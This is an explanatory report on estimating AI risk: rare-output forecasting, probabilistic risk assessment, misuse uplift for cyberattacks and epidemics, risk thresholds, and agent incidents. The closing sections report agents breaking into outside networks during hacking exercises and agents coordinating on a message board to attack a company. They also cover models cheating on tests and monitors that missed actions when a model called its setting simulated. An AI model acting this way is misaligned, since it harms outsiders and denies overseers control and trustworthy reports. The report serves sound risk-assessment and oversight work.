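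Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against larger, held-out sets of queries. In one experiment they asked older Claude models about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts for the riskiest of 90,000 queries, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. Their method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, underestimated the risk 34% of the time. An alternative that fits a bell curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time. Their method is therefore safer for developers, but those who relied on it would still be falsely reassured in about a third of cases.

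The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 50 on average (geometric mean). If 72% were within a factor of ten, the others must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Most of the probabilities in this experiment were tiny, so the errors look small in percentage points, but such errors would matter to a developer with a billion users.

In another experiment, which is closer to an accident, Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that a business might give a model, such as to act as a health assistant, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding a shutdown. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad answer was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell-curve forecast. The errors were 14 and 18 points, respectively, in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had made the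 bad answer the more likely one. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not reflect what it does in open-ended work.

The method has two main weaknesses. It relies on only ten data points, so an unlucky sample can tilt the line. It also assumes that queries after release resemble those in the test, but users find new applications and some adapt their queries to the model. A model that recognises tests could break the assumption too. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend to billions of queries, which is at least six orders of magnitude beyond a sample of 1,000. They may be right, but they tested forecasts only up to three orders of magnitude beyond the sample.

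### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

The methods described so far measure failures that somebody has already identified. Wisakanto and colleagues want to find failures that nobody has identified yet, and to include harms that spread from the system through society. Their method keeps the name and much of the logic of PRA, but starts from a list of an AI system's properties instead of its parts.

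The list has four categories: capabilities (what the system can do), domain knowledge (what it knows about, such as chemistry), affordances (what it has access to, such as the internet) and impact domains (who or what it can affect). Each category divides into groups, each group into aspects, each aspect into clusters of hazards, and each cluster into individual hazards. The assessor takes each aspect in turn and asks what could go wrong if it were as strong as it could plausibly be in this system while the others stayed the same. In further rounds, the assessor considers pairs of aspects, because a system that knows about computer security and has access to a hospital's network is more dangerous than either property alone would suggest.

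For each hazard, the assessor traces a pathway with six elements. For the missing allergy it might look like this:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | The model condenses long documents |
| Hazard close to the source | It leaves out an allergy |
| Intermediate step | A doctor prescribes penicillin |
| Propagation operator (how the harm spreads or grows) | Hundreds of hospitals use the same model, and the errors accumulate |
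| Hazard close to the harm | Patients receive drugs to which they are allergic |
| Terminal aspect | People's bodies |

The assessor can work forwards from the source, as in an event tree, or backwards from the harm, as in a fault tree. The framework covers harm from a system's competence as well as its incompetence. A competent system can cause harm by succeeding at something nobody should want, which an FMEA could easily miss because nothing has failed.

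The assessor then places each pathway in a band for likelihood and a band for severity, and a report card combines the results for the whole system. The bands are coarse, for example one order of magnitude each, because Wisakanto and colleagues do not think the evidence supports precise probabilities. They admit that covering so many hazards leaves less time for each, but say they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question".

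Probability bands avoid false precision, but they widen quickly when an analyst combines them. If a pathway has four steps and each has a probability between 1% and 10%, the pathway's probability is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000. An assessor who gives the pathway a single narrow band must be relying on other evidence or on an overall judgement. Wisakanto and colleagues expect structured expert judgement to be the most common basis for estimating the steps that run through society, so the framework also faces the difficulty of checking experts' estimates of rare events.

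*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts and calls the framework robust and defensible, though Wisakanto is one of the paper's co-authors. It also notes that the EU's code of practice asks developers for "state of the art" risk modelling, but that there is no consensus on what that is.

### Whether hardware methods carry over

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that FMEA and fault trees are the wrong tools for AI. These methods suit hardware because its parts fail at random, at rates engineers have measured. Software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause in the design and will recur until someone changes the design. Trained models are even harder to assess because their designers choose the learning process but don't decide what the models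 learn from it.

One of her examples is a system that looks for skin cancer in photographs. If its training images included too few people with darker skin, it will miss more cancers in those patients. No part has broken, and a second copy would make the same mistakes. An average failure rate can hide the problem. If the system misses 5% of cancers in most patients and 30% in a group that makes up one patient in 20, the average is 6.25%, only slightly above the rate for most patients.

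Khlaaf recommends defining the operational design domain first and assessing the system separately for each use. The assessor looks for hazards in combinations of the application, the people involved, the system's points of entry, protected characteristics such as race, and the assets at stake. This would probably have revealed the skin-cancer problem, which an engineer looking for broken parts might have missed.

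Systematic failures, which Khlaaf distinguishes from random ones, can still have a failure rate. A model that always misses allergies on faint scans fails systematically, but if such scans turn up in 1 file in 1,000, the hospital will see a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The randomness comes from the files and, in many models, also from how they generate text. Unlike a pump's failure rate, this rate depends on the hospital's files as well as the model, so another hospital cannot look it up in a handbook. An engineer needs Khlaaf's operational design domain to make the rate meaningful.

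Wisakanto and colleagues agree with Khlaaf that component failure rates and average times between failures are insufficient for AI, and compare a modern system to a controller that could rewrite its own logic while running. They disagree with her about what to do next. Khlaaf rates each hazard by severity and by how often it occurs, from "frequent" to "improbable", but leaves how to determine the frequency outside the scope of her work. Wisakanto and colleagues do ask the assessor to choose a likelihood band, but it is difficult to know whether the choice is right.

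The engineer can largely avoid this dispute for the hospital's summariser, because the domain is narrow, the exposure is easy to count, and doctors can check a random sample and repeat the check after every update. A general chatbot has no such narrow domain. Its developer can follow Khlaaf and assess each intended use, but those uses may not include a doctor pasting a patient's file into the chatbot. The developer can instead follow Wisakanto and colleagues and include that use in a pathway, but nobody has measured how likely the pathway is.

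## Estimating deliberate misuse of AI systems

The chatbot's developer also has to consider users who want to do harm, such as criminals who use the chatbot to break into companies' networks and demand money. The number of dangerous answers per million queries would not measure the damage these criminals do, because a single dangerous answer may be all a criminal needs, or it may be useless against a company with strong defences.

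AI companies mostly test what their models can do, and add safeguards when a model passes a certain level of ability. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues that ability is only a source of risk, and that the harm also depends on who uses the model, whom they attack and what defences they face. The paper, written at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, proposes a six-step method for estimating harm in units such as dollars of damage per year.

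### Four factors that multiply

The method divides the expected damage from one kind of attack into four factors:

damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

This resembles FAIR, the method for ordinary cybercrime, but it separates the number of attackers from the number of attempts because AI can affect them differently. AI may tempt people who previously lacked the skill to try, and it may let existing criminals work faster. The numbers in this example are invented:

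| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 130 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 26 |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 6.5% |
| Damage per success | $100,000 | $130,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $28.6 million |

The $10 million is the baseline risk, and the extra $18.6 million is the uplift. Each of the four factors rises by only 30%, but the damage nearly triples because 1.3⁴ is about 2.9.

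The probability of success is also a product of the probabilities of each step, since the criminals have to succeed at every one. If an attack has five steps and each works 55% of the time, the whole attack works about 5% of the time. Raising each step to 58% raises the total to 6.6%. An improvement that nobody would notice at any one step can increase successful attacks by about 30%.

Errors multiply in the same way. If AI makes no difference, but experts credit it with a 30% uplift on every factor because they feel it must help somehow, they will also arrive at $28.6 million. The formula may also miss some uplift, because a better chance of success would probably attract more criminals, and Murray and colleagues do not model that link.

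### From benchmark scores to damage

The analyst starts by choosing scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations. They drop implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking a well-guarded defence site, and favour those with a historical record. This is more systematic than usual; Ziosi and colleagues point out that most organisations do not methodically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems. But favouring attacks with a record can exclude attacks that only AI makes possible. Murray and colleagues accept this because they look only 12 months ahead and expect new kinds of attack to be a small part of the risk in that time.

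The analyst then breaks each scenario into parameters that an expert can estimate. A finer breakdown shows more clearly where AI helps. However, an expert who estimates a broader parameter, such as whether a group "gets into the network", can allow for methods that a detailed list would leave out.

The third step is to estimate the baseline from past incidents and have an expert review it. To test the review, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, but he might have missed subtler errors.

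Next, the analyst needs an indicator of how much an AI model could help. Experiments that compare people working with and without AI would be the most informative, but they are expensive, and their results apply to one model that soon becomes obsolete. Murray and colleagues therefore use benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks. They choose ones on which the best models still score well below the maximum, because a test that every model passes cannot be used to compare them.

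To convert a benchmark score into uplift, the analyst asks experts to imagine that a particular task is the hardest one an AI can reliably do. The experts then estimate how likely criminals with full access to that AI would be to succeed at a given step of the attack. They do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, using the IDEA protocol. When a developer releases a new model, the analyst can look up the estimate that matches its score, which saves a lot of work. The conversion is still a judgement, because nobody has data that link success on a test task to success in a real crime.

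The last step is a simulation. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each parameter from that expert's range, and calculates the damage. It repeats this many times to produce a distribution of results. Each repetition uses only one expert's ranges because someone who expects AI to help a great deal with one part of an attack may expect the same of the others.

Murray and colleagues' simulation covers only the experts' uncertainty about average annual damage (epistemic uncertainty). It leaves out variation from year to year (aleatory uncertainty), so it does not give the probability that damage in a particular year will exceed $Y, although they say the method can support such claims. Suppose everyone knows that an attack costing $1 billion happens once in 100 years on average. The expected damage is then $10 million a year, and the simulation would give no chance of a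 higher figure, even though there is about a 1% chance that next year's damage will be $1 billion.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios. They rated attackers from level 1, an amateur with up to $1,000 to spend, to level 5, the most capable states. The last column of the table gives the estimated effect of the best AI available in October 2025 on expected damage:

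| Attacker's level | Target | Attack | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smaller companies and banks | Email fraud | Higher (largest increase) |
| 2 | Organisations with sensitive data | Data theft and extortion | Higher |
| 2 | Smaller companies | Stealing log-ins to sell | Higher |
| 3 | Banks and online businesses | Overloading their services | Higher |
| 3 | Smaller companies | Ransomware | Higher |
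| 3 | Large companies | Ransomware | Lower |
| 4 | Small infrastructure sites | Sabotage | Higher |
| 4 | Large infrastructure sites | Sabotage | Higher |
| 5 | Governments and defence industry | Espionage | Lower |

(Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.)

The researchers found no factor that explained most of the uplift across all nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor. They found no clear evidence that AI lets criminals move on to larger victims in ransomware attacks, and mixed evidence for sabotage.

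Human experts estimated the uplift for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against smaller companies. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Covering all ten parameters, with five benchmark tasks for each, would have required 50 estimates per round, but the researchers skipped parameters whose baseline probability was at least 85%. For the other eight scenarios, they had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five different security specialists. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible values.

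Where both humans and the AI gave estimates, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were as much as 70% lower. Underestimating two factors by 70% each makes their product about 11 times too low, and the humans' estimate of the total increase was in some cases more than ten times the AI's. The researchers therefore think the AI may have underestimated the total risk. If so, the table probably understates the danger in the eight scenarios that no panel of humans assessed.

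The human estimates also had problems. One expert estimated that a parameter would be three times lower with AI than without it, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The AI made a different mistake, sometimes estimating a lower uplift for a model that could do both easy and hard tasks than for one that could do only the easy ones.

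The two "lower" results in the table may be partly an artefact of the narrow ranges the AI gave. It did argue that current tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, but its ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, and this alone can lower an average. Suppose the baseline puts a 90% probability on an average ransom of $1 million and a 10% probability on $20 million, for a mean of $2.9 million. An estimator who believes that AI changes nothing, but who gives a range of $0.5 million to $1.5 million, reduces the mean to about $1 million, which makes it seem that AI cut the ransom by two-thirds.

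The choice of benchmarks is another weakness. One consists of 40 puzzles from hacking contests and the other of 40 real software flaws. Neither tests whether an AI can write a convincing email, yet the largest estimated increase was for email fraud. That estimate may be correct, since the AI estimators cited models' known ability to personalise messages. But it depends little on the benchmark scores.

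Later models have also overtaken those scores. In October 2025 the best results were 55% on the puzzles and 12.5% on the software flaws. The researchers also estimated the risk from an AI that could do every task on both benchmarks, and found it considerably higher. These estimates are probably a better guide to the present, although the estimators had to imagine AI that did not yet exist. The human experts gave wider ranges for more capable AI.

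Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but consider the results useful for comparisons, such as which attacks to defend against first. The comparisons may also be unreliable, because an estimator can change the order of the scenarios if it narrows the range more in some than in others.

### How an uplift result enters an estimate for biology

There are far fewer biological attacks from which to estimate a baseline. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the rate, but the bound is loose. By the rule of three, 20 years without an attack would rule out only rates above 0.15 per year.

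Researchers can instead measure how well inexperienced people do in a laboratory with and without help from AI. Using the result in a risk estimate requires converting a difference in skill into a difference in the probability of an attack. Murray and colleagues cite work by Righetti and Halstead that does this for hypothetical results. It estimates, for example, how much more likely an epidemic started by a lone terrorist would become if AI raised the share of science students able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points.

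With invented numbers, suppose someone makes a serious attempt once in five years, 5% of those who try can make the virus, and one release in ten starts an epidemic. The baseline is

0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.001 epidemics per year

If AI raises the share from 5% to 15%, the rate rises from 0.001 to 0.003 epidemics per year. The uplift is 0.002 per year, a threefold increase. If AI instead raised the share from 1% to 11%, the uplift would still be 0.002 per year, but the increase would be elevenfold. The claims that AI "triples the risk" and "multiplies it by eleven" can therefore describe the same number of additional epidemics.

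The experiment itself adds uncertainty. Suppose 15 of 100 novices with AI succeed, compared with 5 of 100 without it. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% range of about 2 to 18. The estimated uplift then ranges from 0.0004 to 0.0036 per year, before accounting for uncertainty in the other two factors.

A result of "no significant difference" can be just as hard to interpret. If five people succeed in each group, the experiment can't rule out an increase of six percentage points. An increase that large would add 0.0012 epidemics per year, more than doubling the baseline. Ruling out a smaller increase would take many more participants.

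Novices in an experiment also differ from terrorists, who may have more time and motivation but have to work in secret. The experiment measures only laboratory skills, so it can't detect whether AI also persuades more people to try.

### Bayesian networks

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using a Bayesian network, with phishing (fraudulent messages) as their case study. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a probability for every combination of its causes. SaferAI also uses such networks, but mainly to combine the steps of one attack. Jackson and her colleagues want the network to include defences and other conditions, and to show whether the risk has crossed a limit that should trigger action.

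Networks are useful when several steps depend on the same thing. In an invented example, an attack has three steps, and each succeeds half the time. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of the time

Now suppose there is an even chance that the criminals' AI is good at hacking. If it is, each step succeeds 80% of the time, and if it is not, 20%. Each step still succeeds half the time on average, but the whole attack succeeds

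0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 26% of the time

which is twice as often. This is the same effect as a shared power supply for two pumps, except that here the shared cause helps the attacker.

New evidence can also update the network's probabilities. If investigators find that the criminals have completed the first step, the probability that their AI is good at hacking rises from 50% to 80%, and the probability that they complete the second step rises from 50% to 68%. The SaferAI network cannot be updated this way, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, because it contains only the probabilities needed to calculate how likely the whole attack is to succeed. It does allow for some dependence, since experts estimate each step's probability assuming that the previous step succeeded and that the AI has a given benchmark score.

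A more detailed Bayesian network requires more probabilities. An effect with five yes-or-no causes needs 32, and one with ten needs 1,024. In their report on the expert workshop, Jackson and colleagues add that ordinary Bayesian networks cannot contain loops. This makes it difficult to model attackers and defenders who respond to each other. SaferAI's cyber models omit defenders' responses.

The workshop's participants doubted that complicated models were worth using while data remained so poor. Most expected to need several kinds of model. A company can use a detailed attack scenario to see which step to block, and a network may be better for judging whether the total risk has passed a limit. This comparison comes from people with a stake in both methods, since Murray and Jackson helped write the report, but it seems reasonable.

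Murray and colleagues also describe an alternative, which is to measure an attacker's time and money instead of probabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) looked for bottlenecks, which they defined as steps that take at least 10% of an attacker's resources, and measured how much AI reduces the time and money each one takes. These savings may be easier to measure than changes in a probability of success. But someone who wants to know the expected damage still has to estimate how many more attacks the savings would lead to.

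### Checking the estimates

Engineers could eventually compare the Reactor Safety Study's estimates with thousands of reactor-years of operation. No such record exists for catastrophic misuse of AI, and the estimates are meant to prevent the events that would create one.

For common crimes, analysts can compare predictions with what happens. If a model predicts that AI will increase the damage from ransomware tenfold and the damage stays the same, the model is probably wrong. Smaller errors are harder to detect because the baseline also changes. Figures that Murray and colleagues quote for LockBit, a criminal group that supplied ransomware to others, imply an average payment of about $53,000 per attack between 2020 and 2023. The average was about $30,000 in 2024, when the police disrupted the group, and $5,000 in 2025. With changes this large, nobody could have detected from these figures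 whether AI had doubled what LockBit's customers could extort.

The baseline, meaning what attackers could do without AI, will also become harder to measure. Jackson and colleagues point out that once most attackers use AI in some way, there will be few attacks without it for comparison. Researchers may then have to recruit people for experiments to measure the baseline.

Such experiments can check one part of a model. If experts expect AI to raise novices' success rate at a step from 20% to 40%, but novices using AI succeed only 25% of the time in an experiment, the analyst should lower the estimate for that step. Participants at the workshop also recommended recording every assumption in a model with its evidence, and revising the model when new evidence undermines an assumption.

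Analysts can also test whether a conclusion holds when the inputs change. Two models might produce annual damage estimates of $20 million and $200 million, but both show that better staff training would prevent more damage than new software. That result would help a company decide what to buy, but it would be less reassuring if both models relied on the same AI estimator. Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity when an AI model estimates the danger from models like itself.

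### Legal demands and risk thresholds

The European Union's code of practice asks developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to model and estimate systemic risks. According to Jackson and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish the assessments. The law covers risks that could plausibly contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

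The California definition sets a level of harm but no probability, so one developer might read "could plausibly contribute" as 1 in 10 per year and another as 1 in 10,000. Specifying an expected loss would not fix this, because thousands of small thefts can have the same expected loss as a small chance of a $1 billion disaster, and only the disaster would meet the definition.

A risk threshold would replace such wording with a number. Murray and colleagues describe how a developer could apply one to a set of modelled scenarios. Suppose a regulator allows an AI model to add at most $100 million a year to the expected damage from cybercrime, and the developer's scenarios cover a quarter of all such damage. The model may then add at most $25 million a year in those scenarios. If criminals with unrestricted access to the model would cause $80 million in additional damage, the developer's safeguards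 must prevent at least 69% of it. Safeguards that prevent 90% would leave $8 million, and the developer could release the model.

This conclusion depends heavily on the claim that the scenarios cover a quarter of the damage. If they cover only 5%, the limit for them is $5 million, and the model fails. Workshop participants suggested that many current models may give only a lower bound on the risk, because nobody can list every way to misuse a general-purpose system. A lower bound above the threshold would be a good reason not to release a model, but a lower bound below the threshold would not show that the model is safe. The difference between the human and AI estimators could also reverse the result. If the true uplift is ten times higher, $80 million a year remains even after the safeguards.

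Developers have an interest in low risk estimates. Workshop participants suggested that developers should produce at least the first version of a risk model and that independent evaluators should check it. They also thought that no organisation should audit a developer it has advised. Some favoured legal protection for companies that disclose a dangerous scenario before they have a remedy, because a company that fears a lawsuit may prefer not to look for such scenarios.

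It is also hard to measure how well the safeguards work. A red team can estimate how often they stop attempts to misuse the chatbot, but criminals will keep looking for ways around them. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI, partly because people still bypass the safeguards on leading models. Even safeguards that work may prevent less damage than the developer calculates, because criminals blocked from the chatbot may switch to a model that anyone can download and modify.

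## When an AI agent causes the harm

Suppose the manager of the chlorine plant asks an AI agent, a model that carries out a long series of steps by itself, to find a missing delivery record. The record isn't on the plant's computers, so the agent breaks into the supplier's network and copies it. The manager did not ask for a break-in, and the agent's developer did not want one. Is this an accident or an attack?

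The harm is an accident under the definition that covered the tired operator, because no person intended it. But unlike a corroded valve, the agent searched for an opening, and it might have found another if the supplier had closed that one.

### Accident, misuse or misalignment

The 2019 catalogue *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* separates intentional failures, which an adversary causes, from unintentional ones, in which the system produces an unsafe result without one. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort risks by cause instead. Misuse means people use AI to do harm, misalignment means an AI system pursues something its makers did not want, and systemic risks arise from how AI fits into society. They treat accidents as making all three kinds of risk worse. They also cite a review of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which did not fit any single category.

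The choice of category affects what an analyst would count:

| Classification | Category for the break-in | What the analyst would count | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional or unintentional failure | Unintentional | Break-ins per run | The agent's search for weak points |
| Misuse, misalignment or systemic risk | Misalignment | How often the agent uses forbidden means when it has the chance | How often it has the chance |
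| Accident or attack | Accident, such as a network left open | How often staff leave a network open | What the agent does with the opening |

An analyst can include all of this by splitting the estimate:

break-ins per year = runs × P(opportunity) × P(agent takes it) × P(defences fail)

The number of runs is the exposure, and the probability of an opportunity is much like an ordinary accident rate. The last factor, the probability of success, should be estimated for an opponent who looks for weaknesses. If an agent tried to get past the plant's three interlocks, the attacker's 5% chance of success would be a better guide than the one-in-a-million chance that all three fail by accident.

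An AI agent is easier to study than a human attacker in one respect, because a developer can run it through a scenario 150 times and change one detail each time. Nobody can do this with the dismissed technician at the valve. The analyst can therefore observe what the agent does instead of deducing it from assumed goals, as analysts do when they model human attackers.

Not everyone accepts these labels. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, prefers "genie behavior". An essay in Breakthrough Journal calls misalignment an incoherent concept because people apply it both to a model that follows instructions to make a bioweapon and to one that hacks a website to find an answer. This complaint about the word is fair, but it matters less for estimation, because an analyst can count actions outside the scope of a task without deciding what they reveal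 about the model.

### Three sets of incidents and their denominators

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises, some of which were accidentally impossible to solve. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated contacted one another through a shared message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

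Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did because the exercises were misconfigured. Three of the incidents involved one run each and the fourth involved four, for a total of seven runs.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of those runs took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting harm.

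These counts give very different rates, depending on the denominator:

| Developer or tester | Runs with unauthorised actions | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 10 | 122 runs of one exercise | 8.2% |
| Anthropic, first search | 6 | 141,000 transcripts of hacking exercises with possible internet access | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic, wider search | 7 | 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 69 million |
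| OpenAI | About 700 | Tens of thousands of agents | Roughly 1–4% |
| OpenAI | About 700 | About 1,200 agents on the message board | 58% |

Anthropic's second rate is almost 3,000 times lower than its first, mainly because most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no comparable opportunity. A more relevant denominator would be the number of runs in which the agent had an open connection and a task it could not solve in the intended way, but none of these rates uses that count.

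The 700 agents are also much weaker evidence than 700 independent failures. If OpenAI had launched 20,000 agents and each had decided separately, the 95% interval around 3.5% would be only about 3.3% to 3.8%. But the agents shared plans on the same board, and there might have been no attack without it, so for estimating how often such attacks begin, this is closer to one event than to 700.

### Ten runs out of 122

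AISI's count comes closest to an ordinary failure rate, because it has a clear numerator and denominator. The estimate is 10/122, or 8.2%. An approximate 95% interval contains every rate p for which 10 runs would be within 1.96 standard deviations of the expected number:

|10 − 122p| ≤ 1.96 × √(122 × p × (1 − p))

Solving this gives about 4.5% to 14.4%, if the runs are independent. But the average conceals large differences between models:

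| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |

The 8.2% therefore depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. If all seven models had equal weight, and the five with no such runs counted as zero, the average would be 3.4%.

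The runs were probably not independent either. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, and the same mistake in the instructions affected a number of runs. Suppose the runs fall into groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group. The 122 runs are then worth only

122 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 33

independent ones, and the interval widens to about 3–22%.

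Even a precise figure would not measure how often agents behave this way in deployment, because AISI switched off the developers' filters against hacking, gave the agents open internet access, and set them a difficult hacking task. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope. AISI also did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary. Willison (2026), a software developer, found the result "entirely unsurprising" in these conditions. Some agents acted this way even with correct instructions, but AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

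The test informs only one factor in the formula, the probability that an agent takes an opportunity. Suppose people run an agent 100 million times a year, 1 run in 100,000 offers an opportunity like the one in AISI's test, and safeguards stop 99% of attempts. The expected number of break-ins is

100,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.082 × 0.01 ≈ 0.8 per year

If 1 run in 1,000 offers such an opportunity, the estimate is 82 per year. The test does not help to choose between the two.

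The 99% is uncertain too. One of Anthropic's product filters would have denied 66%, 55% and 7% of the agents' actions in three of the company's incidents. Another monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning described the setting as a simulation. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. The agent and its monitor can therefore fail for the same reason. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors catch such behaviour reliably, but they were built recently for this purpose and have not yet faced many unfamiliar cases.

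A rate also depends on what counts as a failure. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs in other AISI tests. Unlike the 8.2%, these percentages count prohibited shortcuts and workarounds, most of which need not involve any outsider. AISI could not get the count by asking the models, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, had a related difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose measured ability depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating.

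### Tests that a model can recognise

Engineers test a pump on the assumption that it will work the same way in service. That assumption may not hold for an AI model that can tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no harmful action. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful actions is 0.3%. But if the model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 100 are informative about its behaviour elsewhere, and the bound is 3%. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no bound. Running more tests of the same kind reduces the sampling error but not this bias.

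Recent measurements by Anthropic suggest that simulated tests can also overstate how dangerous a model is. The company simulated the circumstances of the incidents and had another AI system try to draw out bad behaviour. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had described at least part of the setting as fake. A model that behaves worse when it thinks nothing is real would look more dangerous in an obvious simulation than in ordinary use.

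In the real incident, however, Mythos 5 also described the internet as simulated. The analyst therefore needs to consider both possibilities:

P(harm) = P(takes it for fake) × P(harm if so) + P(takes it for real) × P(harm if so)

Suppose an agent mistakes a real system for a fake one in 1 run in 1,000, does harm in 80% of those runs, and otherwise does no harm. The probability of harm is then 0.08% per run. We can estimate the 80% from a simulation, but not the 1 in 1,000, because an agent that calls a simulation fake is correct.

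An experiment by Anthropic also gives reason to doubt that the second term is zero. Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's transcript from a point just before the model committed to its plan and added evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged that they might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went on acting outside the exercise in about 45%, as before. That 45% should have fallen if the main cause had been the model's belief that everything was fake. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real stopped the model from continuing by the same route.

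In its incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to how often the model engaged with the company's system (69% and 67% of replays). A notice on the system prohibiting access reduced this to 23%, and a direct instruction reduced it to zero. A tester who controls only for whether the model recognises a test would miss the effects of the notice and the instruction.

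Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. It now also attributes them to misalignment, specifically biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

The results also vary between scenarios. Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82% of runs in the first simulation, tried to leave its permitted environment in 59% of runs in a second, and never attacked in a simplified version of the Hugging Face incident. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did severe harm less often than Mythos 5 (27%) but tried to leave its environment more often (70%). Anthropic warns that the other AI system's efforts to provoke harm probably raised the rates, and that it does not know how often such conditions arise in ordinary use. A single "misalignment rate" for a model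 would therefore be hard to interpret without a description of the tests used to measure it.

### What developers claim, and how reviewers respond

Developers could combine such evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic called its pilot report of October 2025 a "risk report" rather than a safety case, to make clear that it was not claiming to have achieved a specific, predetermined level of risk. The company judged the risk of sabotage by its models to be very low but not fully negligible, and gave Claude Opus 4.6 almost the same rating in 2026.

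In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A reader cannot tell from these ratings whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes how the company's August report splits this risk into types and treats each as a product of three probabilities. The ratings are mostly verbal, however, and analysts have no agreed way to multiply "low" by "somewhat low".

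Outside reviewers have mostly agreed with the overall ratings but doubted parts of the argument. In March 2026, METR accepted the rating of "very low but not negligible" for Opus 4.6 but considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. That review covered a danger other than misaligned agents, and METR had access to extensive private data.

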